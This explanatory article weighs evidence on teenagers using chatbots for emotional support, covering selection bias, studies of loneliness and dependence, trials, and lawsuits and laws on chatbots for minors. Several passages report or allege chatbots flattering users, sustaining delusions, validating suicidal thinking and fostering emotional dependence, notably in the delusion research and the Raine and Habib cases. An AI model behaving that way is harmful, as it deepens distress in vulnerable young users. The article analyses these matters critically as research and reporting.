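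The question about low moods would also produce some of the link by itself, because students who are sad, stressed or lonely more often have more occasions to use AI in that state. Even if two students used ChatGPT equally often and for the same homework, the unhappier one would be more likely to answer yes. As the foundation describes it, the question also covers students who used AI without seeking comfort, which helps explain why the result is nearly five times Pew's 12%.

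The foundation surveyed schools enrolled in its own mental health and suicide prevention programmes, not a random sample, and some may have enrolled because their students were struggling. Middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely, whereas RAND found that seeking mental health advice from chatbots becomes more common with age. The July release gives the direction of each association but not its size, so readers can't tell whether students who confide in AI are slightly or much worse off than others.

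### How a harmless chatbot could look harmful

Distressed teenagers have more reason to look for support, so they may be more likely to use chatbots for it. This difference in who uses chatbots, which researchers call selection, would mean that users are more distressed than non-users even if chatbots had no effect on their distress.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 20% are distressed. Of the distressed teenagers, 30% use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 7.5% of the rest, and the chatbots have no effect on anyone.

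| | Use chatbots for support | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not distressed | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

In this example, 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support, the same share as in Pew's survey. Half of the users are distressed, compared with 16% of non-users. A newspaper could truthfully report that teenagers who confide in chatbots are about three times as likely to be distressed as those who don't, even though the chatbots haven't changed any teenager's mood.

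The same pattern would appear even if chatbots helped. If they relieved the distress of 10 of the 60 distressed users, 42% of users would still be distressed, and chatbots would still look harmful. Selection can hide real harm just as easily. If chatbots had made 12 of the other 60 users distressed, 60% of users would be distressed, and a single survey couldn't show how many of them were distressed before they used chatbots.

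The 30% and 7.5% are invented, but strong selection is likely. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* describes the foundation's separate survey with the research company Surgo Health. Young people were two to three times as likely to have used generative AI for their mental health if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they did not know they could get professional help. The example above uses a ratio of four to one. If the ratio were 2.5 to one and total use were still 12%, 38% of users and 17% of non-users would be distressed.

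Distressed teenagers may be more likely to use chatbots in the first place, so researchers often compare users and non-users who are equally distressed. That works only if they measured distress before the teenagers started using chatbots. If they measured it afterwards, they would also be adjusting for any distress the chatbots caused, which could hide the harm. Following the same teenagers over time is better, and randomly assigning chatbot use is better still.

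### Isolation

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, they found that people whose use of social chatbots increased tended to become lonelier afterwards. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using them more did not significantly predict a later change in connection.

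The same study supports both the fear and the main objection to it, depending on the measure. The single question may pick up a kind of loneliness that the broader measure misses, or it may just be noisier. In either case, the order of events doesn't prove cause. A man whose marriage is ending might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel loneliest in June, even if the chatbot didn't contribute.

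Surveys taken at one time are weaker evidence, and some do not ask why people use AI. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI daily. Daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, with a stronger association among younger users. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because odds are not the same as rates. If 20% of the other adults had at least moderate depression, 30% higher odds would mean about 25% of daily users did. That gap could arise if people already prone to depression were somewhat more likely to use AI daily.

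What people use AI for seems to matter more than whether they use it. According to the research review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, one study of Chinese college students linked depression to using chatbots for companionship but not for learning. In another study, young adults who used generative AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it to learn and explore had less of both and were less lonely. Using it for support was linked to loneliness in young men but not in young women.

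These results fit the experts' fear, but the same contrast would appear even if chatbots did no harm, because people who are doing well have little need for a digital companion. The best reply to the claim about isolation is that a chatbot may be company for someone who has none. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of studies on chatbots and well-being, describes users who felt less isolated and students who reported social support from a chatbot, although some of those students worried about privacy and relying on it too much.

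### Emotional dependence

In at least one study of AI dependence, researchers in China surveyed the same adolescents twice to test whether their mental health predicted later dependence and whether dependence predicted later mental health. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that dependence did not predict worsening mental health.

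This result is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that a contented teenager gets hooked and then becomes depressed. It suggests that dependence is more often a consequence of distress than a cause. But a habit that begins as a way of coping can still do harm, for example by taking up hours a teenager would have slept. Two surveys can also miss harm that happens between them or takes years to appear. The study covered only one country and looked at AI use in general, not just confiding in a chatbot.

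It is hard to say how many American teenagers are dependent on chatbots. Vilcarino (2026) reports in *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* that Surgo Health's researchers classed 9% of young people as "emotionally entangled superusers". The researchers defined this group from survey answers, not clinical diagnoses, and another team could have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

Records of what young people type suggest that most use is light. Maheux and colleagues' study of 3,363 young people with a parental monitoring app found that the typical user opened a chatbot app on four days and sent six messages on a day of use. The heaviest user sent 2,865 messages to one app in a day. Days involving emotional support were among the wordiest, behind those involving violence and sexual or romantic role-play. A teenager who confides in a chatbot therefore tends to write more than one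 who asks about homework, but writing a lot about a bad day does not amount to dependence. The researchers did not measure the young people's well-being, and they call for studies that combine such records with measures of well-being.

Heavy users may also fare differently from other users. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* cites an analysis of more than 3 million conversations that found signs of dependence and less social engagement in a subset of people with prolonged daily use. The analysis also linked shorter interactions to better well-being. An average across all users would hide this difference.

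### Displacing friends and treatment

A chatbot replaces a friend only if the teenager would otherwise have talked to that friend. Some teenagers would have. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey cited by Hopelab, roughly one in three teenagers had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a real person.

In the survey by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, 65% of the young people who used generative AI for their mental health said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Without ChatGPT, a teenager in that position may not tell anyone. The Jed Foundation still sees a missed opportunity, because chatbots could direct young people to human support but usually don't.

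Whether chatbots replace treatment is a separate question, and it is harder to answer because treatment is scarce. That scarcity is the strongest argument for letting teenagers use chatbots for support, since telling them to see a therapist does little good if they cannot get one.

Untreated depression cannot fully explain why teenagers turn to chatbots for support, though. If 18% of adolescents have a major depressive episode in a year and 40% of those get no care, about 7% of adolescents have untreated major depression. Even if all of them had confided in a chatbot, they would make up only about 60% of the 12% of teenagers in Pew's survey who got emotional support or advice from one. The rest, at least two in five, either did not have major depression in the past year or were getting some care for it. Many of them may still have wanted help that they couldn't get.

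RAND's second survey found that chatbot use was widespread even among young people already in formal care. The Washington Times (2026) describes chatbot use as a supplement to professional help as well as a substitute for it. For example, a teenager in therapy may ask a chatbot between sessions how to do a breathing exercise. Whether that supports or undermines the treatment depends on the chatbot's answer and on whether the therapist knows about it.

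The Jed Foundation reports that neutral or negative experiences were more common when young people used AI as a substitute for care than when it was part of a broader support system. Erickson-Schroth says the tools often serve as "endpoints rather than pathways" to help. Selection complicates this finding too, because young people without care are likely to be worse off to start with and might rate almost anything lower.

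To find out whether teenagers talk to chatbots instead of people, researchers would have to survey the same teenagers before and after some of them start confiding in a chatbot, asking how often they talk to friends and parents and whether they have looked for professional help. If those conversations declined among new users but not among similar non-users, there would be solid support for the fear that chatbots replace people.

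### Reinforcing harmful beliefs

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is a plausible mechanism for the claimed effect. If a boy writes that everyone at school hates him, a chatbot may sympathize without asking whether it is true, and he may then believe it a little more firmly.

The most detailed evidence comes from people who developed delusions. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes two analyses of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford University, and his collaborators found that the person and the chatbot both contributed to the delusions. The person might introduce a false idea, but the chatbot, which one of the papers calls a "flywheel", kept it going over time.

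These logs show in detail how a belief can grow in conversation, but not how often it happens. Researchers have obtained many of them through the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects chat logs from people who have had such experiences and holds almost 450 stories. People submit logs because something went wrong, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported, so dividing 450 by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would not give a meaningful rate.

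The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis started with someone seeking therapy. Of nine people interviewed after going through a delusional spiral, more than half had first used the chatbot for practical work. Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist, calls it "relational drift" when people who use a chatbot for everything else gradually start asking it about their lives.

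If the same is true of teenagers, a survey question about emotional support could miss some of those at risk, because a boy who went to a chatbot for help with physics homework might never think of their later conversations as support. But the published accounts are mainly of adults, and delusions are an extreme case. There is less evidence on milder beliefs, such as a teenager's conviction that her friends despise her. Chatbots can also weaken such beliefs, for example when a teenager asks one to explain a friend's point of view.

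### Social skills

Adolescents learn to get on with people partly by making mistakes, such as saying something hurtful, seeing that a friend is upset and having to work out how to apologise. A chatbot is always available, does not take offence and needs nothing in return, so a teenager who brings every quarrel to one might get less of this practice.

Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) summarises its researchers' argument in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health that the technology could disrupt how young people learn to handle human relationships. The headline is firmer than their argument, which is about what could happen. The researchers also think that immediate, nonjudgmental guidance might benefit teenagers' emotional development if companies design the technology carefully and add safeguards.

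Both outcomes are believable, but this is the least tested of the five claims. A shy 14-year-old who rehearses with a chatbot how to ask to join a group at lunch may then go and ask, or may settle for the rehearsal. Researchers would need to track what he does at lunch, and follow him for years to show any lasting effect. A child who first confided in ChatGPT at 13, soon after its release in November 2022, is only about 17 now.

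### Trials

Random assignment removes selection bias because distressed people are as likely to be assigned to the chatbot group as to the comparison group. But the best-known trials have studied adults, and the most encouraging ones have tested programs built for therapy.

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a generative chatbot, for mental health treatment. In a trial published in NEJM AI in March 2025, they randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. On a depression scale that runs to 27, scores fell by about six points in the Therabot group and by less than three in the waiting-list group. The effect size for depression was between 0.85 and 0.90, meaning the groups differed by that many standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. Psychologists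 usually call an effect size above 0.8 large.

Therabot's users were compared with people on a waiting list, who get no attention and no reason to expect to feel better, so part of the gain could come from having any treatment at all. The researchers also supervised Therabot's messages and could step in if something went wrong. A teenager using ChatGPT alone has no treatment program or supervisor.

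Dropout is a common weakness of such trials. In a 2017 trial of Woebot, an earlier program with scripted replies, 70 students aged 18 to 28 used either the program or an electronic book about depression for two weeks. The effect size for depression was moderate, at 0.44, but 17% of the students did not complete the second assessment. If the people who leave are those who feel no better, results based only on those who stay overstate the benefit. For example, if 83 of 100 users improve by an average of four points and the 17 who leave do not improve, a researcher who counts only the 83 will report an average improvement of four points instead of about 3.3.

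Evidence on general assistants is more mixed. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a four-week randomised trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT, by text or voice, for open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. It reports that some patterns suggested short-term relief or companionship, while heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and reliance.

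The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. The finding about heavy use, which attracted the most attention, therefore has the same selection problem as a survey, since lonelier people may have chatted more. The randomised comparisons were less alarming. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended conversations, but also tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

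None of these results applies directly to teenagers. An adult with a settled circle of friends has less to lose from a month of confiding in a chatbot than a 13-year-old who is still making friends, and may also be better at recognising bad advice. But teenagers who stop early, as most of those in the keystroke study seem to, would use chatbots less than people in a trial.

### Why users' ratings cannot settle it

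In RAND's second survey, 91.7% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot found the advice helpful.

One reason is that people look for help when they feel worst. Suppose a girl's daily mood varies between three and seven out of ten, and she opens ChatGPT only on days when it is three. Her mood the next day will nearly always be higher, because three is as low as it goes. She may credit the chatbot for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes almost any remedy seem effective to the people who use it.

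The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health found that short-term emotional relief after using AI was common but did not consistently lead to positive experiences over time. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a boy that his father is impossible may make him feel better at once but make the next family dinner worse. He would probably rate the conversation before that dinner, so his rating would not reflect the later effect.

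A rating also doesn't compare the chatbot with the alternatives. The girl knows that the chatbot's reply comforted her, but not whether her aunt would have comforted her more, or whether she would have phoned her aunt if the chatbot had not been there. Two-thirds of RAND's users chose "somewhat helpful", so an alternative could have helped them much more.

Ratings are still useful. Teenagers are the best judges of whether they felt calmer or understood, and chatbots would be hard to defend if most users had called them useless. Ratings can also help identify groups for whom the advice works badly. But advice that users rate highly may help them, harm them or have no lasting effect.

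### What the research lacks

Hopelab staff searched federal research grants and academic journals for work on adolescents and generative AI and found little. Hopelab then asked researchers at the University of North Carolina to find out what scientists knew about the subject. The team, led by Anne Maheux, Kaitlyn Burnell and Anthony Vaccaro, reviewed all 82 peer-reviewed studies of adolescent AI use published between 2020 and 2025, surveyed 100 researchers and professionals, and interviewed 15 experts.

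Most of the research on development was about education, such as whether AI helps or harms students' writing. Less than 15% of the 82 studies, or at most 12, addressed mental health. Even fewer looked at companionship, social development or emotional attachment, the subjects of most of the experts' fears. Hopelab reports that no published study had examined how AI affects the developing adolescent brain. Claims that chatbots "rewire" teenagers' brains therefore have no direct evidence. The question is still worth studying because the brain systems that respond to approval and rejection are especially active at this age.

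The studies come from a few places and use limited methods. Their results are also hard to combine because researchers define AI use differently and measure it with different tools. The gap between Pew's 12% and the Jed Foundation's nearly three in five reflects these differences. A link between distress and "using AI when sad" may not hold for "getting emotional support or advice", so pooling the two could give an estimate that is misleading for both.

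Chatbots also change faster than researchers can study them. One researcher told the North Carolina team that their work was "already outdated and still under review". If a study recruits teenagers in one school year and follows them through the next, companies will have replaced the chatbots it describes by the time it is published. Results about people should stay relevant longer than results about a particular model. For example, if teenagers who have no one to confide in are the most likely to become dependent on a chatbot, that will probably remain true of the next version.

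AI companies could answer some of these questions much faster. They hold the conversations, know how often each user returns and can randomly assign users different versions of a chatbot. With consent and independent oversight, a company could vary how readily its chatbot suggests talking to a friend, then ask teenagers months later how they are and whom they talk to. Researchers outside the companies mostly have to rely on volunteers' logs. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington State's chatbot disclosure law, told Mills Rodrigo that he would like the big companies to be more open with their data, to better inform decisions about regulating chatbots.

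## Lawsuits and laws on chatbots for minors

Courts and legislatures are acting before better research is available. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, filed a lawsuit that Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* calls the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco and separate suits from nine states. None of the main cases has produced a finding that a chatbot caused a teenager's death.

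### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His parents allege that the characters sent him romantic and sexual messages, and that he lost sleep, struggled at school and withdrew from other people. They also allege that when he mentioned suicide, the chatbot kept returning to the subject and no effective safeguard intervened. They sued the company, its two founders and Google, which they say helped develop and finance the service. Tech Justice Law represents the family, so its account of the case is one-sided.

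The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether events happened as the family describes.

People on both sides have overstated her ruling on speech. Tech Justice Law writes that she found chatbot output lacks the human intent needed to count as speech. Courthouse News quotes her more cautious wording, that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she limited this to the current stage of the case and allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' messages. Reason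 reports that she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, criticises her First Amendment analysis as cursory.

No higher court is likely to review that analysis in this case. Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits, including those over the suicides of two teenagers. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists Garcia's case and one brought by the Montoya family of Colorado among them. Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died within a year. The Setzer settlement was still pending in late February, and Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes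 a law firm's claim to a share of the fees. Character.AI's parent company has since filed for bankruptcy, which normally pauses private lawsuits against the company that files but not against co-defendants such as Google.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, a few months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and drew him away from his family.

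OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Calvert's summary of its formal answer, the company points to problems Adam already had and says ChatGPT refused many of his questions about self-harm and directed him to loved ones, crisis lines and other help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argues that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of ChatGPT, since the terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The company objects that the family quoted only selected messages. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder, so the public cannot check either account.

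Both accounts could be largely accurate. A chatbot can refer a boy to a crisis line in one reply and encourage him in another, especially in a long conversation. A hundred referrals also show that the software repeatedly detected danger, at a time when OpenAI had no system for alerting parents. The misuse defence is difficult because manufacturers in product cases are generally responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, and it is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager might ask a chatbot about self-harm.

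Raine is now part of a larger proceeding. The San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years.

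On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reported 33 lawsuits against OpenAI, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he wrote about suicide. His father told KQED that the conversations persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

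### What the courts still have to decide

Much of the San Francisco litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that these rules do not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families answer that the company made design decisions that are defects, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence but will have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

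The plaintiffs also have to prove causation, and Calvert notes that many factors influence a suicide. A jury will have to decide causation separately for each person, so a verdict for the Raines would not settle the Habibs' case.

A ruling on free speech could affect all of them. Calvert argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, which would defeat most negligence claims unless a family could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. Conway has so far ruled otherwise, but a California judge doesn't have to follow a Florida trial court's ruling.

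On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependence, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A deception claim depends largely on what a company told its customers and what it knew, so a state may be able to win without proving why any particular teenager died.

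Character.AI also faces state lawsuits. JCOTS lists one from Kentucky, which alleges that the platform's design addicts minors, and one from Pennsylvania over a character that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

### The cases and the 12%

The lawsuits against OpenAI can't be combined with Pew's figure to estimate the risk to teenagers, because most families who believe a chatbot harmed their child never sue, and some may never learn that there was a conversation. About 2.6 million American teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, while only a handful of the families suing OpenAI lost a child under 18. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts two minors, aged 16 and 17, in the eight cases that lawyers described when they asked for coordination.

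A teenager's suicide after using a chatbot does not by itself prove that the chatbot did harm. If six in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, about 156 of the 2.6 million who use chatbots for emotional support would die each year even if chatbots had no effect. The number would probably be higher, because distressed teenagers are more likely to confide in a chatbot. Some of them would have written about suicide to ChatGPT shortly before they died. Lawsuits also leave out any teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend.

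A court case can still provide evidence that a survey cannot. A complete transcript shows exactly what a chatbot wrote to a child in danger, and a single one is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal tests and emails. But a parent whose daughter once asked ChatGPT about a falling-out can't learn from these cases how worried to be.

Pew's 12% might not even have included a boy like Mathias, who could have thought of his conversations as philosophy.

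### How many states have passed laws

According to JCOTS, legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. A White House executive order had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, which helps explain why so many legislators focused on children.

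New York and California had already passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law, which was part of the state budget, requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, and to tell users that they are talking to AI. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and bars sexually explicit material for users they know to be minors. Operators must also tell minors that they are talking to AI and remind them to take a break every three hours. According to Hopelab, people can sue companies that break the law for at least $1,000 per violation. Pew surveyed teenagers before either law took effect. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026.

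The rules differ a good deal in which emotional uses they reach:

| Rule | Example | Reaches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | SB 243; New York's companion law | Any conversation with a covered chatbot | Teenagers who know it is a machine and confide in it anyway |
| Suicide-response protocol | SB 243; New York's companion law | Recognisable signs of suicide or self-harm | Hints, loneliness, family conflict |
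| Age assurance | GUARD Act (proposed) | Nothing by itself; it decides who gets the other protections | Minors who pass as adults |
| Parental consent | Various state bills | Every use of an account the parent knows about | Secret accounts |
| Limits on humanlike features | Hawaii's HB 1782 (proposed) | Simulated friendship and romance | Plain advice about feelings |
| Ban on companions | GUARD Act; New York's S 9051 | All use of products that count as companions | General assistants, depending on the definition |

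### Notices, protocols and consent

Figueroa writes that most teenagers already understand that AI is not human, and young people told Fischer and colleagues that notices reminding them of this are easy to ignore. Few teenagers would see a break reminder that appears after three hours, since very few use ChatGPT that long without stopping. Washington State requires AI notices every hour for minors, but most of them use ChatGPT for less than an hour a day. JCOTS suggests a notice that stays on the screen throughout.

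Suicide-response protocols address the most serious danger and apply even when a teenager's parents know nothing. But a law can require a company to have a protocol without ensuring that it detects risk well. Chatbots still often miss hints of suicidal thinking, and a teenager who is lonely but not suicidal would not trigger a protocol. JCOTS also warns that nobody has defined "reasonable efforts" and that few states have an agency with the expertise to define the term. California will collect some evidence through annual reports that operators must send to its Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

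Parental consent covers a whole product rather than particular subjects, so a mother who approves ChatGPT for algebra has also let her son ask it about his panic attacks. Most parents told Pew they would not be OK with that use. If a law let them block it, the teenagers most affected would include those who turned to a chatbot because they could not talk to their parents. Christ, who mentors teenagers online, writes in *How AI Disrupts the Teen Mental Health Field* (2026) that children usually understand the technology better than their parents and will find ways around controls. He also cites internal Meta research in which parental controls made little difference to compulsive social media use.

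### Who counts as a companion

A ban would affect teenagers who confide in ChatGPT only if its definition of a companion chatbot covers ChatGPT. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, which could include a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations. The GUARD Act, as introduced, instead covers chatbots *designed* to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT for work and study, and cite its rules against fostering emotional dependence as evidence.

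If that argument succeeded, the ban would probably not cover most of the chatbot use Pew measured. Ryan McBain, who led RAND's surveys, told Fortune (2025) that it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship, and that innocuous conversations "can evolve in various directions". A definition based on the company's intent cannot account for those changes.

Exemptions narrow the laws further. SB 243 leaves out smart speakers and video game characters. Industry representatives requested these changes, which led many advocacy groups to withdraw their support. JCOTS is concerned that such exemptions could excuse mainstream chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are still pressing states for wording that would exempt some of their main products.

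In June 2026, New York's legislature went further and voted unanimously for S 9051, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). The bill still needed the governor's signature. California's governor had vetoed a similar bill, AB 1064, over concerns that it might also block useful AI tools.

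### The GUARD Act and Congress

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require companies that offer them to verify users' ages. Chatbots in general would have to disclose regularly that they are not human and do not provide licensed services such as therapy, and companies could not release a chatbot that encourages minors towards suicide or self-harm. These rules would protect a teenager using ChatGPT even if the ban did not apply to it.

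The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously in spring 2026 to advance the bill. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since, and JCOTS found in August that Congress had not passed any law on chatbots.

Other bills have moved further. On 29 June the House passed a package of child safety measures by a large majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Its chatbot provisions would give minors notices that they are talking to an AI, crisis resources and a reminder to take a break after three hours, but would still let them use companion chatbots. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

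Two newer Senate bills address emotional use more directly. The SAFE KIDS Act responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The other, described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children. Companies have their own interest in a federal law if it overrides state laws, as the SAFE BOTs Act, for example, would do by blocking states from regulating the same matters.

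### The case for a ban, and its costs

Supporters of the GUARD Act want to bar minors from AI companions altogether. The best reason for a ban is that it does not depend on a lonely 14-year-old heeding a warning or on her parents finding out in time. Garcia (2025) criticized the design of these products in written testimony to the Senate, objecting to a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". JCOTS concludes that companies' voluntary commitments on social media have been largely ineffective, which also counts against relying on their goodwill with chatbots.

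Most of the young people Fischer and colleagues spoke to said that bans alone would not work. Many would get around the age checks, and some might end up on worse products. Fischer and colleagues ask what teenagers will do if adults remove a source of support without replacing it. But a ban that some teenagers evade may still reduce overall use, as stricter filters did for some Character.AI users. The outcome depends on how many would stop and how many would move to worse products, and nobody has measured either.

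A ban also requires age assurance for all users, including adults. Asking for a birth date protects privacy but does almost nothing to verify age. An identity document is reliable, but it links a person's legal name to an account in which they may have written about abuse or their sexuality. Estimating age from behaviour spares most people from showing a document, but it requires analysing what they write and is sometimes wrong. If a chatbot had 50 million adult users and wrongly classed 2% of them as minors, a million adults would have to send a selfie or an ID to regain access. A company can still hold these records after it stops keeping its promises about them, as the proposed sale of Character.AI's chat histories shows.

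In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) rejects age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Christ accepts that age assurance brings privacy risks and large errors, but says it may be one of the only ways to tell a minor from an adult. One of the teenagers he mentors found selfie checks intrusive but thought they served a good purpose.

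### Changing the chatbot instead

Christ would ban the most humanlike features rather than the product. He argues that these features lead children to overlook a notice that they are talking to an AI and to treat a program as a friend, a partner or a trusted adult. His proposal could cover both ChatGPT and Replika, and teenagers could still ask either one how to handle an argument. He has noticed that mentees who use companion chatbots heavily sometimes give him blunt commands as if he were a chatbot, though he acknowledges that teenagers were blunt before chatbots existed.

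It is hard to decide which features to ban. A chatbot that claims to miss its user is an easy case, but one that replies "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" is more difficult because the same warmth may persuade a frightened teenager to keep reading until the crisis number. JCOTS also found little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm across the population. It would make a less humanlike model the default and let adults choose otherwise, so a mistaken restriction would do less harm.

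Figueroa would regulate how chatbots behave, requiring companies to design them to minimise dependence, sound less certain when giving social advice and encourage users to talk to parents, friends, teachers or professionals. She also wants schools to teach young people the limits of AI advice. Her approach would cover the ordinary conversations that bans and crisis protocols miss, and it would keep chatbots available to teenagers who have no one else to talk to at night.

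Its weak point is enforcement. A regulator can check whether a notice appeared, but it would need an agreed measure of dependence and access to months of conversations to judge whether a chatbot fosters it. Companies could also comply by adding "talk to someone you trust" to every reply, which would not help teenagers who have already tried talking to someone.

Fischer and colleagues, whose co-authors include Figueroa and a high school student, argue for involving young people in designing and regulating chatbots. They suggest teen advisory councils, design sessions and testimony before committees, with pay and safeguards for participants. Teenagers can predict better than legislators which checks their friends will evade, and teenagers proposed that chatbots nudge users towards other people throughout a conversation instead of repeating that they are machines. Consulting teenagers does not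 settle what the rules should be, though, and Fischer and colleagues accept that clinicians and ethicists must contribute too. Advisory councils may also attract confident teenagers with time to spare. Those whose experience matters most here, such as teenagers who have told a chatbot something they have told nobody else, are the least likely to volunteer to discuss it before a committee.
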